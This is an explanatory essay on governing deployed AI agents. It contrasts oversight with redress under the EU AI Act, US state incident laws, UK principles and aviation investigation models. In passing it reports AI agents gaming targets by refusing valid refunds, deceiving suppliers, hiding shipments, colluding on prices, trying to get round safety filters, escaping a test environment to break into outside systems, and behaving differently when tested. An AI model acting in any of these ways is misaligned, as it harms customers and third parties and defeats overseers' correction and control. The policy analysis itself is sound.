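# Oversight and redress in governing deployed AI agents

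## Two tasks after an AI agent is deployed

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, making payments or changing records, with little step-by-step direction from a person. For example, a system that reads a customer's request, checks the order and issues or refuses the refund is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains a shop's returns policy is not. Businesses already use agents in customer service, sales, software operations and internal administration, according to *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law. Refund processing is among the uses it lists. As of March 2026, most businesses kept such agents within narrow limits, and the agents often passed cases to human staff.

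Once an AI agent is in use, someone has to oversee it, which means continuing to check how it behaves and having the power to change or stop it. Someone also has to provide redress to the people it harms, by reversing a decision, apologising, repairing damage or paying money. AI governance (the laws, standards and company policies that apply to AI) often fails to separate the two. The think tank Chatham House observed that "accountability" in AI principles often means impact assessments, audit or oversight, and that many sets of principles don't provide for remedy. Some of the overlap is reasonable. Chatham House describes a remedy in human rights law as consisting of reparation, accountability for those responsible and measures to prevent a recurrence, and such measures would normally be called oversight.

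People disagree about whether one institution should do both jobs. Some want investigators who do not assign blame or decide compensation, some want complaints to inform supervision, some would review whole systems instead of single cases, and some would rely more on lawsuits.

### Who is involved

The provider is the company that develops an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when a deployer chains together several companies' systems with tools of its own choosing, the chain as a whole has no provider in the sense of the EU's AI Act. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), companies that build agents on someone else's model will probably also lack the information needed for robust oversight.

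An affected person is anyone an agent's action touches, including people who never chose to use it. For example, an AI travel agent can cancel a trip for a second passenger who never used it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish these people from the user or institution that gives the agent its authority. They argue that affected people need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy, because the user's control over the agent doesn't protect anyone else.

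### The refund agent

A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to handle 200,000 refund requests a month. The agent wrongly refuses 1,000 of them, worth $80 each, so customers lose $80,000 a month. Only 30% of the affected customers notice the error, while the rest assume they misread the returns policy or never check. Of the 300 who notice, 10% complain, so the retailer receives 30 complaints.

Oversight and redress would approach this agent differently on at least six points.

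| | Oversight | Redress |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the system behaving well? | What does the deployer owe this person? |
| Unit examined | The system, through the pattern of its actions | One decision and its effect on one person |
| Who starts it | The deployer, the provider or a regulator | Usually the person who lost out |
| When it acts | Continuously, ideally before anyone loses anything | After the harm |
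| Proof required | Enough evidence of a fault to justify a change, often statistical | Evidence that this particular decision was wrong |
| What it can order | A correction, tighter limits or a shutdown | A reversed decision, an apology, repair or money |

Oversight and redress require different proof. If one decision in 200 in a sample is wrong, the retailer has a good reason to change the agent, but the sample doesn't prove whether any given customer should have received her money. A customer with a receipt and a date can prove her own case without showing anything about the other 199,999 cases.

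The two questions can also have opposite answers. If an error rate of one in 200 is lower than that of the staff who used to do the work, an overseer could reasonably approve the agent for use, but the retailer would still owe 1,000 people $80 each. Conversely, if an agent tries and fails to open a database it has no permission to read, an overseer would want to know, even though nobody was harmed and there is nothing to redress.

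Suppose that the agent sometimes ignores the retailer's extended returns period. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the CMA's guidance for businesses, uses this fault in its worked example of a refund agent. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for its agent as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. Someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers and quickly refine the prompts and workflows if they find a fault like this one. If the retailer does that well, it prevents next month's 1,000 wrong refusals, but last month's customers are still $80,000 short. The worked example has no step for finding the people whom the agent has already turned down, and the guidance mentions compensation only as something that a business might have to pay after enforcement.

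Redress without oversight compensates some customers but doesn't correct the agent. The complaints desk reviews 30 cases, decides in favor of all 30 customers and pays them a total of $2,400. The other 970 customers whose valid requests were refused get nothing. The agent refuses another 1,000 valid requests the following month, because nobody on the desk is responsible for finding out why it made the mistake or has the power to change the agent.

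To compensate every affected customer, someone has to use the review's diagnosis to search the old logs for every refusal with the same fault, then pay those customers without waiting for them to complain. This requires both the evidence from oversight and the powers of redress. Whether anyone does it depends a lot on who holds the logs, who holds the complaints, and whether those people talk to each other.

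### The channels

A channel is a way for people to discover a failure and act on it. In monitoring, people or other software routinely check an agent's actions while it works or soon afterwards. Monitoring can cover refusals that no customer has questioned, but it tends to find only the faults that somebody thought to look for. In incident reporting, an organisation notifies a regulator or adds a record to a shared database when an AI system has caused harm (an incident) or could have but did not (a near miss). Others can then learn from the failure if somebody noticed it and was willing to report it.

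An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints free of charge and usually recommends remedies. Some ombudsmen can also investigate without a complaint, which is called an own-initiative investigation. A review board is a standing panel that examines decisions or systems and issues findings. The effect of those findings depends largely on whether the deployer has to follow them. Courts hear one party's claim against another and can order compensation or forbid a practice. Few people will sue over $80, so small losses reach a court mainly when many claimants join or a public authority brings the case.

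Ombudsmen and courts handle redress, but they can also provide oversight alongside monitoring and incident reports. Two cases about older software, neither involving an AI agent, show this. According to Chatham House, a Finnish tribunal in 2018 found that a lender had discriminated when it refused credit to one individual, and prohibited the lender from using that method of deciding. In 2020, a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop using SyRI, a program that scored social security claimants for their risk of fraud. Both cases began as legal challenges and led to orders about the system itself.

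A channel for reporting problems can also exist without leading to any action. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, included a route for escalating problems to management in a simulation with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, every message to management got the same stock response, which acknowledged the report but left open whether anyone would act on it. The model ignored customer complaints that should have led to refunds, and the simulated customers could complain only to the model, which had their money.

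### How agents go wrong

The refund agent's errors might be simple mistakes, such as misreading a date, or they might come from an alignment failure, in which an agent pursues something other than what its users, its deployer or the public could legitimately want.

One common kind is gaming a target, where the agent does well on a measure by means that nobody would have approved. If the retailer rewards low spending on refunds, the agent can score well by refusing valid claims. Something close to this happened in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a simulation in which each model gets $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Claude Opus 5.5 refused customers' refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. No real customer lost anything, and an instruction to maximise money encourages such conduct to some degree, so the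 result is weak evidence of how often a retailer's agent would do the same. It does show the failure harming outsiders, while the owner of the vending machine gains and has no obvious reason to complain.

Some agents in the same tests were deceptive. Opus 5.5 lowered the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 21% and quoted them to a new supplier as the real ones. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

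Other agents exceed their permissions. Anthropic monitored real use of Claude Opus 5 within the company and caught occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The model was trying to finish the user's task and showed no sign of an independent goal. Even at this low rate, an agent that produced 200,000 outputs a month could make up to 20 such attempts, and a customer would be unlikely to see any of them.

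An outsider can also redirect an agent by planting instructions in a web page or email that it reads, a technique called prompt injection. An agent may behave better when its context suggests it is being tested than in ordinary use, which makes good test results harder to trust.

The kind of failure matters a great deal for oversight but hardly at all for redress. The customer is $80 short whether the agent misread a date or found that refusals improved its score. Correcting the date rule fixes the misreading for good, but an agent that refuses to improve its score will probably find another way to refuse until the retailer changes the scoring.

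### Why agents make the distinction pressing

Companies had complaints departments and quality control long before AI, but a fault in an agent repeats across every request it handles, while an employee who misreads the returns policy wrongs only the customers on one shift. The losses are often small for each person but large in total. The refund agent's $80 refusals, for example, add up to $960,000 a year. Chatham House notes that processes built on individual complaints tend to handle significant harm to a few people better than harm to many. It therefore recommends allowing group complaints against a whole system as well as individual ones.

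Some actions are also hard to undo. A late refund is easy to put right, though the delay may annoy the customer. But if an agent cancels a reservation and the flight then fills up, the passenger can only be compensated, and a message sent to the wrong person can't be unread. For actions like these, oversight an hour later is no better than redress, so the check has to come before the agent acts.

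An agent may leave a full record of its steps, but the deployer or provider normally holds it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes a retail or airline service agent that follows policy and logs every call, yet leaves the person it harms with no recourse. To challenge an action, a customer needs a way to identify it, the policy the agent applied, a named reviewer and a remedy. Another traveller affected by the action needs the same things and may not know that an agent was involved.

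Shi and DiFranzo also checked how often public documents about agents describe such arrangements. They gathered 63 documents published since 2020, including 46 research papers and 17 other items such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They deliberately favoured documents with enough detail about how an agent runs. One person coded the documents, marking each function as present, partial, unclear, absent or, rarely, not applicable. To count as present, recovery required a route to undo, pause, compensate for or repair an effect in the outside world, so merely retrying a task did not qualify. Contestability required a route by which a person could challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy, so a feedback form with no documented review did not qualify.

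| Function | Present | Partial | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or traces of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| Checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| Recovery (undoing or repairing an effect) | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| Contestability (a way to challenge an action) | 1 | 28 | 34 |

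Only one of the 63 documents clearly addressed contestability, and it was a general framework for designing AI that people can challenge. No document about a working agent clearly did so. Yet 30 of the 63 clearly acknowledged effects on third parties. The documents describe well what an agent can do and the record it leaves. Their gaps are in oversight as well as redress, since checkpoints and independent checkers, which are oversight tools, are nearly as rare as recovery.

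The counts measure only what a reader can find in public documents, and a deployer may have controls that it never publishes. The "partial" column is large, so a more lenient coder could have reported a much milder result, and no second coder checked the judgments. A separate word search found a similar pattern, with a mean hit rate of 0.49 for language about tools and traces and 0.11 for language about checkpoints, independent checks, recovery and appeal. Genre also explains part of the gap, because a benchmark paper has no customers and a retailer would normally put its complaints procedure in its terms of sale. This explanation is weaker for the 17 documents outside the research literature. None of them clearly described recovery, although the sample is small.

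## How current AI rules divide oversight from redress

Current AI rules mostly cover oversight in detail and leave redress to other laws. The clearest case is the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate machinery. It imposes many duties to monitor systems, report incidents and correct faults, but gives people hardly any way to get a decision reversed or a loss repaid. Most of the confusion about whether the Act offers redress comes from its complaint procedure, which doesn't entitle anyone to a remedy even though it appears under the heading "Remedies".

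### Which agents the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act doesn't define "agent", but Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that agents meet every part of its definition of an AI system. Which duties apply depends on what the agent does and whose rights it affects. Most duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which are either safety components of regulated products (Annex I) or systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing (Annex III).

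According to Nannini and colleagues, a customer service agent that processes refunds has to meet the Act's transparency rules, chiefly by making clear to customers that they are dealing with AI. It is high-risk only if it forms part of credit or insurance decisions. The retailer's refund agent doesn't, so the retailer could refuse 1,000 valid claims a month without breaching the high-risk rules.

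Suppose instead that an employer uses an agent to screen job applications, and the agent sometimes misreads employment dates and rejects qualified people for lack of experience. This agent is high-risk because recruitment is on the Annex III list.

Two kinds of regulator would share the supervision. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build agents. National market surveillance authorities, which check products after they go on sale, supervise most AI systems, including most agents. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) gave the AI Office exclusive charge of most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, but a separate company that deploys such a system stays under national supervision. A rejected job applicant might therefore have to write to a national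 authority about the employer and to the AI Office about the agent's provider.

### What the Act gives the overseer

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people overseeing it in use can understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. A recruiter at the employer who noticed the misread dates could overrule the rejection before the applicant heard about it. This is as close as the oversight rules come to correcting a single decision, but the applicant can't make the employer's staff use this power. Nannini and colleagues also warn that agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, may learn to evade oversight.

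Under Article 26, the employer, as deployer, must assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the agent poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authority and suspend use. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. The notice helps an applicant who already suspects an error, but Article 26 doesn't let her see the logs.

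Under Article 72, the provider has to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, and check whether the system still complies with the Act. Deployers can supply this data, so a provider could learn from rejected applicants' complaints that its agent misreads dates. But the article doesn't provide for finding the applicants the agent already rejected. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on providers' plans for this monitoring, with a voluntary template.

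*Article 73*, as reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days at the latest. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

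- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses aren't reportable, because the definition requires an outcome, and most of the hiring agent's errors probably aren't either. If the agent rejects good candidates because it misreads dates at random, both they and the employer lose out, but nobody has to report anything. But if it misreads CV gaps left by maternity leave, it may be discriminating against women, which would be a reportable breach of fundamental rights.

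The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists accountability and early detection of risks among the aims of Article 73. "Accountability" here means the provider answers to a regulator. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell the injured person that a report exists.

Article 55 applies to companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce those risks, track serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The draft guidance on Article 73, which the European Commission (2025) published for consultation, does not cover this reporting duty. The omission is significant for agents because a fault in one model can affect every agent that other companies have built on it. Like Article 73, Article 55 gives an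 injured person no direct remedy.

Once the AI Office acts against a system under its charge, it has strong powers. Under the European Union's Omnibus it can inspect premises, copy records, order a company to explain its system and impose fines. Several details of these powers show how far they are from redress:

- Fines go into the EU's general budget.
- The AI Office can close a case by making a company's own commitments binding. The commitments have to secure compliance with the Act, and nothing requires them to include compensation.
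- The company has a right to see the case file, but the Omnibus gives the complainant no such right.
- The AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, which seems to stop it from passing evidence to someone who is preparing a claim for damages.

The AI Office does have to publish its final decisions, so a finding against the company could still help a claimant in court.

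Article 77, which the Omnibus amended, links oversight to redress more directly. A public body that enforces fundamental rights law can obtain documents about an AI system through the market surveillance authority if it needs them for its work. An equality body handling a rejected applicant's complaint could use this power to get the provider's records on the hiring agent. The power covers only fundamental rights, so it would help an applicant whom the agent rejected over maternity leave but not one whose dates it misread at random.

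### What the Act gives the harmed person

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which gives a right to an explanation, is in a section titled "Remedies" (European Commission, *Article 86*), along with Article 85, on complaints. Neither article lets a person obtain money, an apology or a new decision.

Article 85, as reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, allows any person or company with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act to complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account "for the purpose of conducting market surveillance activities" and handle it under its own procedures. The Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* page shows that the Omnibus did not change the article.

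One reading is that such a complaint informs the supervisor but entitles the complainant to nothing. The wording supports this, since it gives market surveillance as the complaint's purpose and doesn't mention a decision on the complainant's own case. So does the range of people who can complain. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* points out that companies have the right as well as individuals, and a complainant needs no special interest in the matter. A rival recruitment firm could complain about the hiring agent on the same terms as the applicants the agent rejected, which would be odd if the complaint were meant as a route to compensation.

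The complaint must also concern an infringement of the AI Act, not just a loss. The retailer's agent didn't break the Act by refusing the customer's valid $80 refund, so she probably has no grounds to complain under Article 85. She could complain that the agent never told her it was AI, but that wouldn't get her the refund.

Under the Omnibus, the AI Office's obligation to respond depends on who asks it to act. If a national authority asks, the AI Office has four months to reply whether it will use its powers, and must give reasons if it won't. If an individual complains under Article 85, the AI Office "may" use its powers, but the Omnibus sets no deadline and requires no reply.

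This reading holds despite three counterarguments, because none of them shows that a complainant is entitled to have her own loss put right. First, Article 85 applies without prejudice to "other" remedies, which suggests that its drafters thought of a complaint as a remedy too. Second, a complainant may care more about stopping the agent than about money, and a complaint can lead to that. Third, the Omnibus requires the AI Office to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes a right to good administration, so a complainant could argue that the Office owes her at least an answer within a reasonable time.

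The separation seems deliberate. The European Commission's *Recital 170* page gives the legislators' explanation that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights AI systems harm, and that the complaint is an addition. The AI Act doesn't settle whether those other laws, which include consumer, data protection and product liability law, do provide effective remedies. None of them was written with agents in mind.

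Article 86 is more useful to an individual. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* sets out. For example, an employer might tell a rejected job applicant that she has two years of experience when her CV shows seven. She has then found the error, but the employer doesn't have to reconsider her application.

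*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that explanations of AI decisions must allow people to challenge those decisions effectively. According to an essay from the research programme AlgoSoc, the right to explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act is likely to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with a similar right in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

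### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the remaining AI Act was due to apply. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. The European Union attributed the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and appointing national authorities.

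The delay covers Articles 14 and 26 but not Articles 72, 73, 85 and 86, which are in a different chapter. According to the amended dates reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, these four have applied since 2 August 2026. Articles 72, 73 and 86 probably have little effect yet, because they concern high-risk systems and the EU has also postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. An applicant whom the hiring agent rejects this month therefore has no secure right to an explanation under the AI Act, though she may have one under the GDPR.

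Article 85 already has some effect, because people can complain about breaches of the rules in force. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists those rules as the bans on certain practices, the duties on general-purpose models, the transparency rules and the duty to train staff. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

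Many agents may be exempt from the high-risk rules even after 2027. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, they don't cover it, or later copies of the same model, until its design changes significantly. If a provider first sells its hiring agent in November 2027, employers could keep buying it for years without the provider having to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

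It's unclear how well this exemption fits agents, whose behaviour can drift as they accumulate memory and feedback. Nannini and colleagues describe a similar difficulty elsewhere in the Act, where it is hard to distinguish expected adaptation from a "substantial modification". They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts.

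### American state laws and the UK principle

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous behaviour by an AI system, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, an explainer for Reuters. Three states have passed laws for the developers of the most advanced models. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, compare their deadlines:

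| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Now | Start of 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incidents covered | "Critical safety incidents" | Essentially the same | Essentially the same |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths and injuries after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals it, and harm from a catastrophe, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. This last category doesn't require a victim, so on this point California's definition is broader than the EU's definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta judge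 that no agent that has broken out of its developer's control so far has clearly met California's definition. The refund agent and the hiring agent would never come close to meeting it. California's law applies to developers, so the companies that deploy these agents have no duty to report under it.

California's law also has a revenue threshold, which mainly affects the duty to publish how a company assesses the risk of catastrophe. That duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, while the duty to report incidents also covers smaller developers of frontier models. A violation can cost up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

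Incident reports in California go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests, so a victim couldn't use such a request to find out what the developer had reported. Members of the public can also report an incident to the office, but the law gives them no claim for compensation. New York's law doesn't create a private right to sue either.

Older American laws more often require companies to tell the people affected. All 50 states require companies to notify individuals when a breach exposes certain personal data, as Merken and Scarcella note, and federal securities rules require listed companies to tell investors about major cyberattacks within four business days. Where no such law applies, the timing can be up to the company. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance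 scheme, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In its 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government instead gave existing regulators five principles, one of which is "contestability and redress". Under this principle, users and affected third parties should, where appropriate, be able to contest an AI decision or outcome that is harmful or creates a material risk of harm. Including third parties improves on Article 86, which covers only people subject to a decision. But the principle combines redress with oversight, since contesting a harmful decision is a step towards redress, while contesting a risk of harm is closer to oversight. The principle also created no new rights or routes to redress at that stage, according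 to the white paper, so the refund agent's UK customers would still depend on ordinary consumer law.

### The first EU enforcement test

The AI Office first used its new powers in response to incidents involving agents under test, not agents in commercial use. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

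OpenAI reported the break-in, but whether it had to is in dispute. Fischer and Presta note that the attack caused no death or injury, didn't disrupt critical infrastructure and arguably did no serious harm to property, so it may not have been a "serious incident". The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches in that term, but they aren't binding.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, so some lawyers argue that it doesn't cover these incidents. The exemption applies to testing before a model goes on the market, so the answer may depend on which models were involved and whether they were already on sale.

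On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised the report two days later. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that theory, the Commission wouldn't need to show that anyone failed to report a serious incident. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, so there was no formal case as of 6 December.

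The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but nothing in the Act directs any of that money to the organisations that the agents broke into. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. The answer would help establish the EU's interest in the case, but it would not provide for repairs to the affected systems.

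### The rules by task

| Rule | For the overseer | For the harmed person | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Staff who can override or stop the system | Nothing she can demand | Hiring, credit and similar uses: December 2027 |
| Article 26 | Monitoring, logs, suspension of use | Notice that a high-risk system is in use | Same as Article 14 |
| Article 55 | Incident reports to the AI Office | Nothing directly | Applies |
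| Article 72 | The provider's data on performance | Nothing directly | Applies, with little effect yet |
| Article 73 | Incident reports within 15 days | Nothing directly | Applies, with little effect yet |
| Article 85 | Complaints as information | A right to complain, but not to an outcome | Applies |
| Article 86 | Nothing directly | An explanation | Applies, with little effect yet |
| California SB 53 | Incident reports within 15 days | No claim for compensation | Applies |
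| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | No private right to sue | Start of 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Incident reports within 72 hours | Not a compensation scheme | Start of 2027 |
| UK principle | A standard for existing regulators | An expectation, but no new right | Non-statutory |

The law is clearest about who must monitor a high-risk system and which authority they must inform. It is less clear when one complaint has to serve both oversight and redress. Because Article 85 falls under the heading "Remedies", someone who complains to an authority under it may expect help with her own case, while the authority may treat her complaint as further evidence about a product.

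Most of these rules don't address third parties. If an AI travel agent cancels a second passenger's trip, no deployer has made a decision about her with a high-risk system, so she can't ask for an explanation under Article 86. Most also don't address people who never complain. The AI Office can order a company to keep its logs, but none of these rules requires anyone to search those logs for people to compensate.

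## The case for investigating incidents apart from blame and compensation

Some safety researchers think the law is right to keep incident reports separate from compensation claims, and would separate them further. They argue that an investigator who can't punish anyone should learn more than one who can, because the people who know most about a failure are often responsible for it and will probably say less if their account could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of their job.

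Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries. They concluded that one system could in theory serve both learning and accountability, but that such systems are "rare in practice" because the two goals often require opposite designs. For example, few companies will voluntarily report their own mistakes to a regulator if they expect to be fined. They suggest that governments may need to build a separate system for each goal.

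*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that "blame games and finger pointing" draw attention away from how accidents happen. It recommends a "just culture", the aviation term for not punishing people for honest mistakes while still holding them accountable for reckless ones.

Most people who want incidents investigated apart from blame and compensation want AI governance to copy aviation, where airlines, regulators and investigators are separate organisations. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to improve incident reporting under the EU AI Act by separating reports from liability and setting up independent investigators. *Beyond Training* argues that when the three roles are not separated, operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

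### How aviation separates investigation from blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the international standard for investigating aircraft accidents, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Under clause 3.1, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability" (reproduced in SKYbrary, *ICAO Laws and Regulations*, 2022).

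Courts and regulators can still assign blame, but any proceedings about blame or liability must be separate from the Annex 13 investigation, according to ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015).

Clause 5.12, as SKYbrary quotes it, bars investigators from releasing witness statements, cockpit voice recordings, medical information or the opinions in their analysis for purposes other than the investigation. The stated reason is that people may stop speaking openly to investigators if they expect their words to be used in a lawsuit or disciplinary hearing. A country's justice authorities can still release a record if they decide that the benefit outweighs the damage to this and future investigations.

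In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but can't regulate airlines. Section 1154 of title 49 of the US Code goes further than Annex 13 by barring anyone from using any part of a Board accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The Board's rules apply this bar to reports that contain its conclusions, such as the probable cause, but not to its investigators' factual reports. A passenger's family suing the airline can therefore show the jury what investigators found in the wreckage, but has to prove the cause with its own experts.

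A similar rule for AI agents could keep an investigator's conclusions out of court without hiding the logs. Suppose an investigator concludes that the refund agent refused valid claims because the retailer rewarded low spending. A customer couldn't use that conclusion as evidence, but she could still use the record of what the agent did with her request.

Aviation has had trouble keeping its investigations independent. In March 2026, ICAO amended Annex 13 because some investigations had been stopped or handed to other organisations, leaving final reports late or unpublished. New guidance suggests that a country with a conflict of interest could delegate the investigation to another country or invite outside observers. The amendment, which takes effect in November 2028, also makes clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to all the evidence without delay.

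### What happens to a pilot's report

The NTSB mostly investigates after something has gone badly wrong. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects reports of smaller mistakes, which pilots, controllers and other aviation workers submit voluntarily. NASA runs it on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes using it after briefly flying into the corner of controlled airspace by mistake. Another radio call had drowned out the part of a controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Nobody was hurt, but the same confusion could have caused a collision on a busier day.

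A report like this goes through five steps:

1. The pilot describes the event on a form, and gives a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA stamps the report with the date. Analysts read it and, if the hazard looks urgent, alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the pilot.
3. An analyst may call the pilot to clear up details, which wouldn't be possible if the report had been anonymous from the start.
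4. NASA returns the stamped strip to the pilot as proof of filing, and removes names and other identifying details from its own record.
5. The remaining account goes into a database that anyone can search. NASA also publishes lessons from the reports in a bulletin called *CALLBACK*.

The pilot gets limited immunity in return. The FAA can't use the report itself to enforce its rules. If it learns of the violation some other way, such as from the controller, it can still record it, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence. To qualify, the pilot must file within 10 days and not have been found in violation in the previous five years.

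The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows the pilot isn't competent to fly. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached. The immunity applies only to FAA penalties, so anyone the pilot injured could still sue.

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System because pilots had reason to distrust the FAA, which can take away their licences. Wei and Heim say pilots trust NASA partly because it has no such power and doesn't regulate airlines. They also note that a regulator may prefer not to ask for reports that could make it look bad.

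The Aviation Safety Reporting System had received more than 2 million reports by 2023, an average of over 40,000 a year since 1975. Most safety events harm nobody, so a system that only collects reports of harm misses most of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm.

It's hard to tell how much of this success comes from NASA's role. The US rail regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted recipient with no power to punish evidently isn't enough to make such a system succeed. Wei and Heim also credit the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in designing ASRS.

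### What the model would mean for AI agents

Public databases of AI incidents already exist, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that they lack investigators like those in aviation. The databases rely mainly on news stories and voluntary submissions, which rarely include an agent's logs.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026 for the AI policy research organisation, makes seven recommendations to fill this gap:

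1. Require companies to report near misses as well as harm.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish which agent was responsible for an action.
5. Specify what data the developers of the most advanced models must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which are rules that limit how a report can be used against the organisation that made it.
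7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

GovAI uses the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face to illustrate the problem. The voluntary investigations that followed produced useful lessons but were too narrow to answer important questions. California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, and EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation.

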